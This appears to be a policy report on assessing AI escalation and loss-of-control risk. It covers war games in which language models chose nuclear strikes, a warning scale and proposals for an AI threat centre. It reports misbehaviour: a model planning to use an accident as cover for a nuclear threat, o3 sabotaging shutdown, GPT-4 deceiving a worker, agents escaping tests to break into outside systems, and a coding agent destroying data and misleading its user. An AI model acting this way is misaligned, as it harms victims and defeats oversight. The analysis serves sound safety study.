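Suppose two states have automated defences that each respond to the other's last move with a fixed multiple of its force, *a* for the first state and *b* for the second. If the second state accidentally makes a move with a force of 1, the first responds with a force of *a*, and the second responds to that with *a* × *b*. If each state responds once per round, the force after *n* rounds is (*a* × *b*)ⁿ. The exchange therefore dies out if *a* × *b* is less than 1 and grows if it is greater than 1.

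The exchange therefore dies out if *a* × *b* is less than 1, stays at the same level if it equals 1, and grows if it is more than 1. Suppose each response takes ten seconds, and a duty officer needs five minutes to see and understand the alert. By then the two systems will have made 30 responses between them, or 15 rounds.

| First state's multiple | Second state's multiple | Force when the officer looks |
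|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 237 |

The officer finds the incident effectively over if both multiples are 0.8, but finds a force more than 200 times the original if both are 1.2, even though each response is only slightly stronger than the last.

The third row is the most worrying because the exchange grows fifteenfold even though the first state always answers with less than it received. Its officials could truthfully describe their system as restrained. One side's restraint prevents escalation only if it outweighs the other side's excess.

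Something very similar happened to the price of a biology textbook in 2011. Two Amazon booksellers priced *The Making of a Fly* with software. One always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Because the product of the two multiples was above 1, the price kept rising and passed $23 million before a seller stepped in. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, worked out the multiples by watching the prices change. The programs updated the prices only about once a day, but the sellers didn't check them despite having plenty of time.

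Misjudging the size of an attack can have the same effect as aggression. If both states intend to respond with 0.8 times the force used against them, but each overestimates the damage by 30%, each response will actually be 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, times the previous one. The force would then more than triple before the officer looked, even though both governments had ordered their systems to de-escalate.

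Real conflicts are more complicated than this. Force isn't a single number, an agent might choose a different kind of response, and every system eventually runs out of actions it can take. That last point suggests capping what a system may do without approval. Delays would also help. If each response had to wait a minute, only five would occur before the officer looked, and with both multiples at 1.2 the force would have reached about 2.5 instead of 237. States could adopt caps and delays without an agreement, though agreed limits and hotlines would help more.

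### Earlier war games and simulations

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first war games on this subject, run by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. Human players managed an East Asian crisis set in a future where the United States, China and their allies all had many autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, much as a government might put troops on alert.

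The players used autonomy as a signal, which the simple calculation leaves out. A government that wants to look determined may deliberately remove the human check that would have slowed things down. But this was a single game, and its designers had decided in advance what the machines could do, so it is better evidence of how escalation might happen than of how likely it is.

Some later simulations replaced the human players with language models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes games in which eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. The five models tested, now several generations old, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

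Neither experiment shows whether people would have done better in the same position. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by having 214 national security experts work in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then having language models simulate the teams' decisions. The models' and experts' responses broadly agreed in many respects, but the models' responses "can be more aggressive", and changes in the scenario affected them considerably.

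Later papers have sometimes stated this result more strongly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models in that study as "significantly more aggressive than human participants", omitting the "can". An assessor who cited Payne's version would be claiming a general tendency, whereas Lamparth and colleagues found that the tendency depended on the circumstances.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

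Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time and chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

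At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic strike. Threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. Neither side ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, each time in a game with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule raised a slightly less extreme choice to the top of the scale. Some of the paper's footnotes misleadingly describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen all-out war.

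Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. In open-ended games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. A government that tested this model only in open-ended scenarios would have judged it very cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.

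The study's accidents are its closest parallel to agents acting without orders, and they happened in 86% of the games. The side that had the accident knew it was unintended, but its opponent saw only an escalation. Models sometimes exploited this. In one game, Claude wrote that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would read both as parts of one plan. Human leaders might be tempted to do the same, which would make it harder to believe a government that truthfully blamed its software.

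### Two newer tests and one model's three results

Payne's results are alarming, but a larger study from August 2026 found a different pattern. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. Experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers.

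In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same recommendation in all five attempts at the same escalation prompt only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question a minute apart might receive very different advice without knowing it.

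The country being advised also mattered. Across the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some deliberately threaten early use. But an assessor who wants to know how a rival's AI adviser might behave should not test the model only as an adviser to the United States.

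*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a much starker choice. In a board game between two invented nations, only the model's side has nuclear weapons, the opponent can't retaliate, and launching wins at once. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Instructing it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%.

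GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results can be set side by side.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a single question | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis against another model | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move of a game in which launching always wins | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

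The figures measure different things, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in an answer. If a model recommended nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, it would have about a 28% chance of doing so at least once in a crisis with 16 independent decisions, which is about the average length of Payne's games. This explains only part of the gap between the first two rows. The rest must come mainly from what the researchers asked the model to do.

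The same arithmetic applies to machine speed. If a system makes a reckless choice in 1% of its decisions, and makes 300 independent decisions before anyone can review them, the chance of at least one reckless choice is about 95%.

### Objections to the simulations

A fair criticism is that the prompts produce much of the aggression. Payne told models that they led a rising power whose opportunity might not come again, or a declining one whose credibility was at stake. Claude cited both that instruction and its role as the aggressor when it explained one of its nuclear threats. The game also described one of the two leaders to the models as unpredictable, so it is harder to treat Gemini's boasts of unpredictability as a trait of the model. Touchent went further and designed a simulation in which launching was the winning move.

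The settings are also unrealistic because real leaders have allies, advisers and the option of waiting for better information. Jensen and colleagues offered no way to negotiate with conditions or ask for more intelligence. When they added a "None of the above" option to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time, though the alternatives the models proposed mostly resembled an option already on the list. Touchent used a board game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and that refusal may be more realistic than how the models played the game.

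The model faces no real consequences in a simulation and may treat it as a game. The same is true of human players, so the comparison of people and models by Lamparth and colleagues is more informative than its modest size suggests. Payne and Touchent have no human players to compare with, and neither do Jensen and colleagues.

Defenders of this research reply that the concern is models influencing the advice people use to make decisions, and that nobody is proposing to let a language model launch missiles. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Chinese ship case supports the defenders' reply better than any simulation does, because a chatbot with no authority caused aircraft to take off.

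The bigger problem for a threat assessment is that these experiments mostly study decisions at the wrong level. The models play presidents, who have time to write out their reasoning. Escalation at machine speed would probably begin with agents that decide whether to block an address or disable a server on a computer network. Of these studies, only RAND's game examined speed.

Researchers should be able to run a more relevant experiment. They could build two simulated networks like those of Britain's AI Security Institute, give each a team of defensive agents with permission to strike back, and start the exchange with a false alarm. They could then measure the force of each response to estimate the multiples in the calculation above, which are invented. They should repeat every run many times, because Jensen and colleagues often got different answers to the same question.

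An assessor could judge from the existing studies, with moderate confidence, that how readily a model escalates depends heavily on how people set up its task. The studies do not provide enough evidence to estimate the probability that AI will cause a war.

### The US Army's plans and the case for automation

In October 2026, news reports disclosed that the US Army had plans for its own autonomous hacking agents. The idea of letting software act at this speed goes back to at least 2014, when Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents, said the agency was working on a system called MonsterMind that would strike back at attackers automatically. The NSA did not confirm this. Snowden worried that the system might hit an innocent country, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries. The Army's plans fit the strategy Hegseth announced in January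 2026, which aims to make the American military an "AI-first" force.

The danger from such agents depends mainly on what they are allowed to do outside their own networks. A system that only blocks attacks on its own networks, as Britain's planned Cyber Shield is meant to, has a multiple of zero in the calculation above because it sends nothing back, so the exchange ends with the first move. An agent that enters foreign networks has a multiple above zero, even if it is ordered only to look around.

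Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that the target of a network intrusion can seldom tell spying from preparation for an attack. An intruder who wants to read a power company's plans needs much the same access as one who wants to turn off the power. Human spies already create this problem, but they can be in only so many networks at once. A large group of AI agents could enter hundreds, and the country that found them would have to guess whether they were there to spy or to prepare an attack.

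Agents can also go beyond their orders, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Those break-ins led to embarrassment and an apology. If an Army agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems without orders, Beijing would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered it, since the agent would belong to the American armed forces and would be doing roughly what they had built it to do. A developer can publish its logs to show that an attack was unintended, but an army would be very reluctant to do so because the logs would reveal its methods.

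There is also a good case that autonomous agents can make escalation less likely. An automated defence that stops most attacks lets leaders get through a crisis without retaliating, whereas a government that expects to lose its power grid within minutes has a strong reason to act first. Software also doesn't get tired or angry. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's open-ended games, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one of them was slowly losing territory.

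Using machines can also reduce the pressure for revenge, because nobody dies when they are destroyed. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would very likely have decided differently if the aircraft had carried a crew. In RAND's game, however, Wong and colleagues found that crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because risking lives shows commitment. Commanders may also take more chances with equipment they are willing to lose.

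A second AI system might have caught the error in the Chinese ship report before it went out, if it had been given the original manifest and told to look for reasons why the first answer might be wrong. A system from a different developer would have been most useful, since two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

Automation can therefore calm a crisis or escalate it, depending largely on the rules governments give their systems. An assessment should record what each important system may do outside its own network, how quickly it responds, and how long a person needs to stop it. It should cover systems on the analyst's own side as well as the rival's, because the analyst needs both sides' multiples to tell whether their product is above or below 1.

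## Warning indicators and an AI threat centre: two proposals for assessing agents

An assessor who knows what each AI system may do and how long it takes a person to stop it still needs a way to notice growing danger. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that surveyed practitioners, has proposed a list of warning signs and a scale for scoring them. Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, has proposed a permanent centre where the government and AI companies would share what they know. The companies hold most of the evidence, so an intelligence agency could do little with the list without something like the centre.

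### Indicators and indications

American intelligence analysts developed indications and warning early in the Cold War. They wrote down what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving forces or stockpiling equipment, and watched for it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to AI. It defines an *indicator* as a behaviour that would be a warning sign, and an *indication* as documented evidence of that behaviour. For example, if the indicator is an agent taking passwords that nobody gave it, a server log that shows an agent doing so is an indication.

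On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide in the middle of a test whether an alert was serious enough to stop the test. A list agreed in advance would have given them something to check the alert against.

The US military defines both terms by what they reveal about an adversary. The Institute defines them only by what AI systems do, so analysts can use its definitions when there is no adversary. The Institute developed its seven indicators from four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, as well as interviews and two crisis exercises.

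| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing another goal while appearing to cooperate | Models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get round controls | Models learned to target vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs through lies or omissions | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a test designed to block bots |
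| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Taking access, permissions or data beyond what the operator allowed | None under this heading |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions | A game-playing agent ran past a coin that researchers had moved, because it had learned to head for the end of the level |
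| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | ChatGPT's answers changed during 2023 |

The evidence is uneven. The ChatGPT study, by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, compared versions from March and June 2023 and found that some answers had got worse. The Institute concludes from this that contact with users had eroded the models' safety training, which the study didn't show.

The empty cell is for the indicator that best fits the attack on Hugging Face. In February the Institute had described the relevant behaviour and ways to detect it, such as looking for unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. It had also described an experiment in which models copied themselves to what appeared to be outside servers, but had classified the experiment under scheming and self-preservation.

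Several of the indicators also reintroduce intent into the assessment. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as an agent hiding its mistake to avoid correction. The agent may instead have filled a gap with plausible data, as language models often do, and been wrong about the recovery. Because the same log would fit either explanation, an analyst should record that the agent destroyed data and misled its user, and treat the motive as a separate judgement with lower confidence.

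### The summer incidents on the warning scale

The Institute's scale runs from 0 to 5. The Institute compares it to Britain's terrorism threat levels and to DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
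| 3, high | A consistent pattern of incidents across deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system has pursued its own objectives with cascading effects |

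The Institute took no position on which level applied in February. The summer's break-ins allow a test.

The Hugging Face attack meets the criteria for Level 4. The agents acquired resources without authorisation when they took administrator control and used other people's accounts. They coordinated to get past security controls, which the Institute counts as manipulation. They also pursued a good test score by harmful means, which it counts as a sign of goal misgeneralisation. Their escape from an isolated test environment would be enough for Level 4 on its own, because it undermined a safety mechanism. The attack doesn't fit Level 5, because Hugging Face cut the agents off and OpenAI eventually shut the models down.

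The Medicare breach belongs at Level 3. The agent took access it hadn't been given and used a harmful method to finish an ordinary research task, so two indicators occurred together. Level 2 is also defensible, because the breach involved a single agent and did little harm. The attacks by Anthropic's models during security exercises fit Level 2 best. The attacks reached real organisations, but one partner had built all the tests, and the models, which had been told the targets were simulated, concealed nothing.

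For the overall level, a pattern across companies matters more than any single case. According to a summary in CNAS's *Featured Reports*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests in summer 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) also describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents tried to upload malicious code to a software repository. Together, these incidents put the overall level at Level 3 or higher.

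### Problems with the scale

It is harder to say whether the overall level should be 4, because the first Level 4 criterion lists four conditions and the Institute doesn't say whether all of them must hold. If three indicators in one case are enough, the world was already at Level 4 in 2025, since the Institute found deception, self-preservation and scheming in the deleted database case. Yet the Institute describes that case as isolated and quickly contained. If all four conditions must hold, the Hugging Face attack reaches Level 4 only through the alternative criterion.

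The scale also places research at its low-risk end. OpenAI's warnings in May and June came from its own tests, so an analyst who saw only those would have reported Level 1, which the Institute colours green and labels "low". Two weeks after the June alert, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A better dividing line would be whether an agent could reach other people's systems. A test with a possible route to the internet would then count as a deployment.

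Incident counts can also mislead if assessors don't know how many times the agents ran. If developers made their agents a tenth as likely to attempt a break-in on each run but ran them a hundred times as often, there would be ten times as many attempts. The warning level would rise, as it should when potential victims face more attempts, but a minister might wrongly conclude that the safety work had failed. Assessors need both the total number of incidents and the rate per run, and only developers can supply the number of runs.

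A low level might also mean that nobody is looking. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. This matters most for scheming and deception, because an agent good at either would leave few indications. Assessors should therefore state, with each published level, how much of the developers' activity they could see.

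Britain's terrorism levels avoid some of these difficulties because each one represents how likely an attack is. "Substantial" means that an attack is likely, and officials lower the level when an attack becomes less likely. The Institute's levels describe what has already happened, and it sets no period after which old incidents stop counting. The experiments will therefore continue to count, so the level can probably never be 0.

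### From laboratory tests to deployment

Most of the Institute's cases come from experiments, which can overstate or understate the risk. Researchers often design a test to provoke bad behaviour, so o3's sabotage of 79 out of 100 shutdowns is weak evidence of how often it would resist in an office. When the testers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models resisted less often, though they didn't stop altogether. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found in 2025 that models behaved better when they detected that they were being evaluated, so a clean result may mean only that the model detected the test.

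An assessor can reasonably use a laboratory result to put a behaviour on the watch list, but shouldn't assume the behaviour will be as common in deployment. Estimating how common it is there requires records of ordinary use. The Institute reaches a similar conclusion, and its working group wants continuous monitoring after release because one-off tests won't be enough for the next generation of models.

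### Control, severity and persistence

The Federation of American Scientists considers control alongside capability and intent. It argues that weak oversight of a powerful system is at first a vulnerability but can lead to a loss of control in which the system itself becomes a threat.

That describes Hugging Face well, but it can lead to double counting. If an assessor doubles both the threat score and the vulnerability score because OpenAI was slow to stop its agents, one weakness quadruples the estimated risk. The simplest solution is to count the developer's ability to stop the agent only in the threat score, and the victim's defences only in the vulnerability score.

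In their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research grade outcomes instead of behaviours. They use two criteria, severity (how much harm an event does) and persistence (how hard it is to end). A "deviation" does limited harm and people can correct it. "Bounded" loss of control is far more serious, though people could still contain it in principle. "Strict" loss of control is permanent.

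On these measures, both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach were deviations, the lowest grade, while the Institute's scale puts the Hugging Face attack at Level 4, one step below an emergency. Both grades can be right, because an incident can do little damage and still give reason to worry about the next one. An assessment should report both, since readers may overestimate the damage if they see only "Level 4" or dismiss the incident if they see only "deviation".

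Stix and colleagues also suggest focusing on where people deploy a system, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do with them. Governments can change those things now, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a model's bad tendencies.

A Senate bill from September 2025 counts an AI system that acts contrary to instructions or outside its intended scope as a loss-of-control scenario. That definition might cover a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200. The Institute's narrower definition applies only when the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse the result, and even the Hugging Face case is borderline under it.

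### A sample assessment entry

An entry on undirected attacks could combine these ideas with the usual American rules for stating likelihood and confidence. The judgements below are illustrative but based on the public record.

| Part | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Event | During 2027, an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's computers although no operator ordered or intended it. |
| Capability | The most capable American models can break into defended networks without human help. Open-weight models are some months behind. |
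| Access | Agents often have internet access for their work, and some have escaped from isolated tests. Many public bodies have unrepaired flaws in their systems. |
| Tendency | Agents are more likely to try forbidden methods when permitted ones fail and they have time to continue. We do not know the rate per run. |
| Ability to stop | Victims and developers have ended every known case. One developer took a week after an attack ended to recognise its own agents, and longer to shut down every version. |
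| Likelihood | At least one new break-in is very likely. It is very unlikely that one will interrupt an essential service, such as a hospital, for more than a day. |
| Confidence | We have moderate confidence in the first judgement, because more than one developer has confirmed such cases. We have low confidence in the second, because there is no record of such an event to learn from. |
| Main assumption | Developers will continue to detect and disclose break-ins. If they do not, the public count will fall while the danger stays the same. |
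| What would change the judgement | We would raise it if an agent continued against outside targets after a serious attempt to shut it down. We would lower it if independent auditors searched a year of developers' records and found no break-ins. |

"Very likely" means 80 to 95% on the American scale, and a calculation supports that estimate. If break-ins happen independently at an average of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻ʳ. At least four became public in 2026: Hugging Face, Medicare, the German wiki and the attacks by Anthropic's models. If better containment halves that to two a year, the chance is about 86%. At one a year, it is 63%, which is only "likely". One company was responsible for three of the cases, so they were not fully independent, which is one reason to claim only moderate confidence.

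The entry gives separate judgements of frequency and severity. A minister could use the frequency judgement to justify a reporting law and the severity judgement to decide how much to spend on backup systems for hospitals. The last row answers two questions that the Federation of American Scientists wants policymakers to ask of any AI proposal: what evidence would challenge it, and whether that evidence will arrive in time.

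Agents have already broken into systems and out of them. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) thinks that full escape and infiltration by an AI insider are still hypothetical but may be close. An assessor could give each of these four activities its own entry, because a third or fourth break-in like the one at Medicare would be little evidence of whether an agent could survive on its own.

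### Hersman's case for a fusion centre

Somebody has to gather the evidence for such entries. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that the government and the companies improvised during the dispute over Anthropic's models in June because they lacked shared facts and a standing channel for communication. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where they would exchange classified and company-sensitive information. It would also write risk assessments, run classified tests of advanced models and pass on warnings in a crisis.

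Companies would supply patterns among suspicious users, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, questions about information too dangerous to publish, and evidence of foreign targeting or misuse. They would not hand over trade secrets or logs that identify users. In return, the intelligence agencies would tell them which groups are seeking which capabilities. A company can design better safeguards if it knows what a weapons programme lacks.

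Hersman would start with biological threats. In 2025 tests, an advanced model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own field. She worries that biology has no equivalent of the channels that exist for computer attacks, and predicts that cyber threats "won't take center stage for long".

Her article came out on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion and six days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, so its focus on misuse is understandable. But her list of information does not clearly cover agents that misbehave without a malicious user. The centre would need to add an explicit category for such events, or it would miss warnings like OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

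Hersman's proposal only partly settles what authority the centre would have. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which has legal powers to combine intelligence from many agencies and rules to protect information about Americans. Her centre would neither collect foreign intelligence nor enforce the law. She leaves open which department would house it, and some of the export-control problems may need new legislation. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered work on partnerships with industry within 120 days, and she hoped to attach the plan to that work.

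In *The Case for the Creation of an AI Threat Fusion Center*, a podcast discussion, Hersman and Wiley (2026) present the centre's initial expense as worthwhile in the long run, but they give no budget, so nobody can check that. Under the proposal, companies would share the costs and lend staff, and pre-vetted outside experts could serve temporarily. As a rough illustration, 100 specialists at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, before any spending on secure buildings or computers. That is a small sum for American intelligence, and finding 100 people with both the skills and the clearances would probably be harder than funding them.

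### What CNAS and the Pentagon offer instead

In December 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed spreading the work across existing agencies. According to EconoTimes' *Uncontrolled AI Cyberattacks Pose Threat to U.S. Security, Analysts Warn* (2026), Maria Dooling, Ben Hayum and Paul Scharre wrote that AI itself was emerging as a threat actor and that a serious loss of control could be months away. In July, CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) had already called the Hugging Face attack a shift from theory to reality.

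They want the FBI to set up a unit to detect and stop uncontrolled AI activity. A victim like Hugging Face could then call someone who would consider from the start that the cause might be an escaped test. The company that had lost control would find the unit less attractive than Hersman's centre, because the FBI could not match the centre's promise not to punish it.

They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, the money and legal power to evaluate models before release. This would fill a gap, since developers can currently decline testing. But one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so testing before release would not have covered it. The CNAS paper warns about this danger from internal models. The power to test should therefore begin when a developer first lets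 a highly capable agent run for long periods, even inside the company.

War games are the cheapest proposal, and RAND has already run one, a scenario called Robot Insurgency, four times with different participants. The participants first had to advise the president on a massive cyber attack of unknown origin, then learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. A new round could give one group the sample entry beforehand and another the usual assessment, then compare how soon each group considered that an undirected agent might be responsible. This would test whether the assessment changes decisions, as it is meant to.

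CNAS's most original idea is for the Commerce Department and industry to map the computing resources worldwide that a self-replicating AI could use. The map might be manageable for the largest models, because few places have enough specialised chips. For small open-weight models, it would include a vast number of ordinary servers and soon be out of date. A complete map would also be valuable to thieves. Commerce could start with the biggest providers and ask each how quickly it could identify and cut off a customer that turned out to be an agent. CNAS's related proposal for stronger checks on who rents computing services would help with that.

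The jobs that EconoTimes lists do not include writing the overall assessment. The FBI would know about cases, the testing centre about capabilities and Commerce about computers, but somebody would still have to combine what they know into a judgement.

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee might do part of this. Congress created it in the defence authorisation act for 2026 to study where advanced AI is heading, what rivals are doing with it and how the armed forces should adopt and control it. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its report is due in January 2027. Their authority to change what military agents may do should help. But the committee focuses on the Pentagon's own future and doesn't regularly receive information about what happens inside AI companies. It could still make a useful start by publishing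 one judgement, with its date, about military systems acting without direction.

### Objections to a new centre

Companies may not share information with an AI threat centre. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach before it told Australia, and a new office in Washington would not have changed its reasons for keeping quiet. Hersman proposes protecting companies from liability and cites a 2015 law that does so when they share information about computer attacks. But Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system under that law had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

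Protection can also go too far. Victims would have good reason to object if a company could escape punishment for its agent's break-in by reporting it to the centre. American aviation has a sensible compromise, in which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. An AI centre could likewise protect companies that report agents that misbehaved without harming anyone, but not companies that hid a break-in.

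The centre could also well duplicate existing bodies. The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, already works with companies, universities and allies, and NSA (2025) describes it as a focal point for securing AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The testing centre at Commerce has its own links with developers, as does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Hersman replies that none of them can combine legal authority, classified computers and cleared staff from both sides. She may be right, but the NSA already has most of those things. A trial inside the NSA's centre would show within a year whether companies contribute anything new, though some would distrust an agency that also spies.

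Putting analysts in one building doesn't guarantee that they will connect the evidence. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him, and the National Counterterrorism Center, the model for Hersman's proposed centre, had access to the relevant reports but didn't put them together. The local fusion centres that Homeland Security supported after 2001 are a worse precedent. A 2012 Senate investigation found that their reports were often poor, and the department could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on them.

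Secrecy would limit who benefits from the centre's warnings. Hersman expects cleared company staff to remain few, and all of them to be American citizens, but the people who most needed a warning in summer 2026 were engineers at Hugging Face and officials at an Australian health agency. She proposes "tear lines", versions of a report with the secret parts removed. For undirected action the centre could usually go further and publish, because the evidence comes from company logs and there are no spies to protect. Companies would resist some of this disclosure, and Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, warns that they already have considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. Hersman's plan to give them a share in governing the centre could add to that power. They should therefore help decide how the centre protects their data, but not vote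 on the conclusions of its assessments.

The most persistent worry is that a threat centre would be biased towards finding threats, because its budget would depend on them and much of its information would come from companies that benefit when their products seem powerful. Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) accepts that well-known companies' agents went on a "hacking spree" this year but denies that agents go rogue. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle position between the cybersecurity specialists and those who see the incidents as a crisis in aligning AI with human intentions. If a centre hired from only one of these groups, its assessments would predictably reflect that group's view.

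Some arguments for urgency would justify alarm whatever the evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. Perhaps it should, but then no warning level could remove it from the list of priorities, and a minister couldn't tell from the figure which measure would reduce the risk or by how much. Warnings that something is "months away" have a similar weakness. In June the Five Eyes agencies said that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Agents have since broken into many organisations, but without a date or a definition of "overwhelm" nobody can say whether the agencies were right.

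A centre could guard against threat inflation by publishing a few dated judgements each year and having outsiders score them. If it called twenty events "very likely" and only eight happened, Congress would know that it was exaggerating.

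## Attribution research: tracing an agent to a model, an operator and a state

Before a threat centre could publish judgements about AI agents, it would need to know which break-ins agents had carried out and who, if anyone, had sent them, but investigators often can't tell. Egan and Nie wrote in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (February 2026) that the US government had no systematic way to find out whether an attack had used new AI capabilities. Several research groups have since learned to recognise an agent, and often the model it runs on, from the traces it leaves on other people's computers. It is much harder to get from the model to the person or state that sent the agent.

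### How investigators attribute attacks today

Investigators usually start with the attackers' infrastructure, such as the servers they rented and the web addresses they registered. They compare any malicious code with code from earlier attacks. Shared code connected the spying programs Duqu and Flame to Stuxnet, which had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Investigators also study the intruders' working habits, including their hours, favourite tools and usual route through a network. MITRE, an American nonprofit, keeps a public catalogue of the techniques each known group uses.

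Secret intelligence can settle a case that forensic evidence leaves open. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and a security camera near its office. Evidence from that kind of access is more convincing than anything on a victim's server, but governments can seldom publish it without losing the source.

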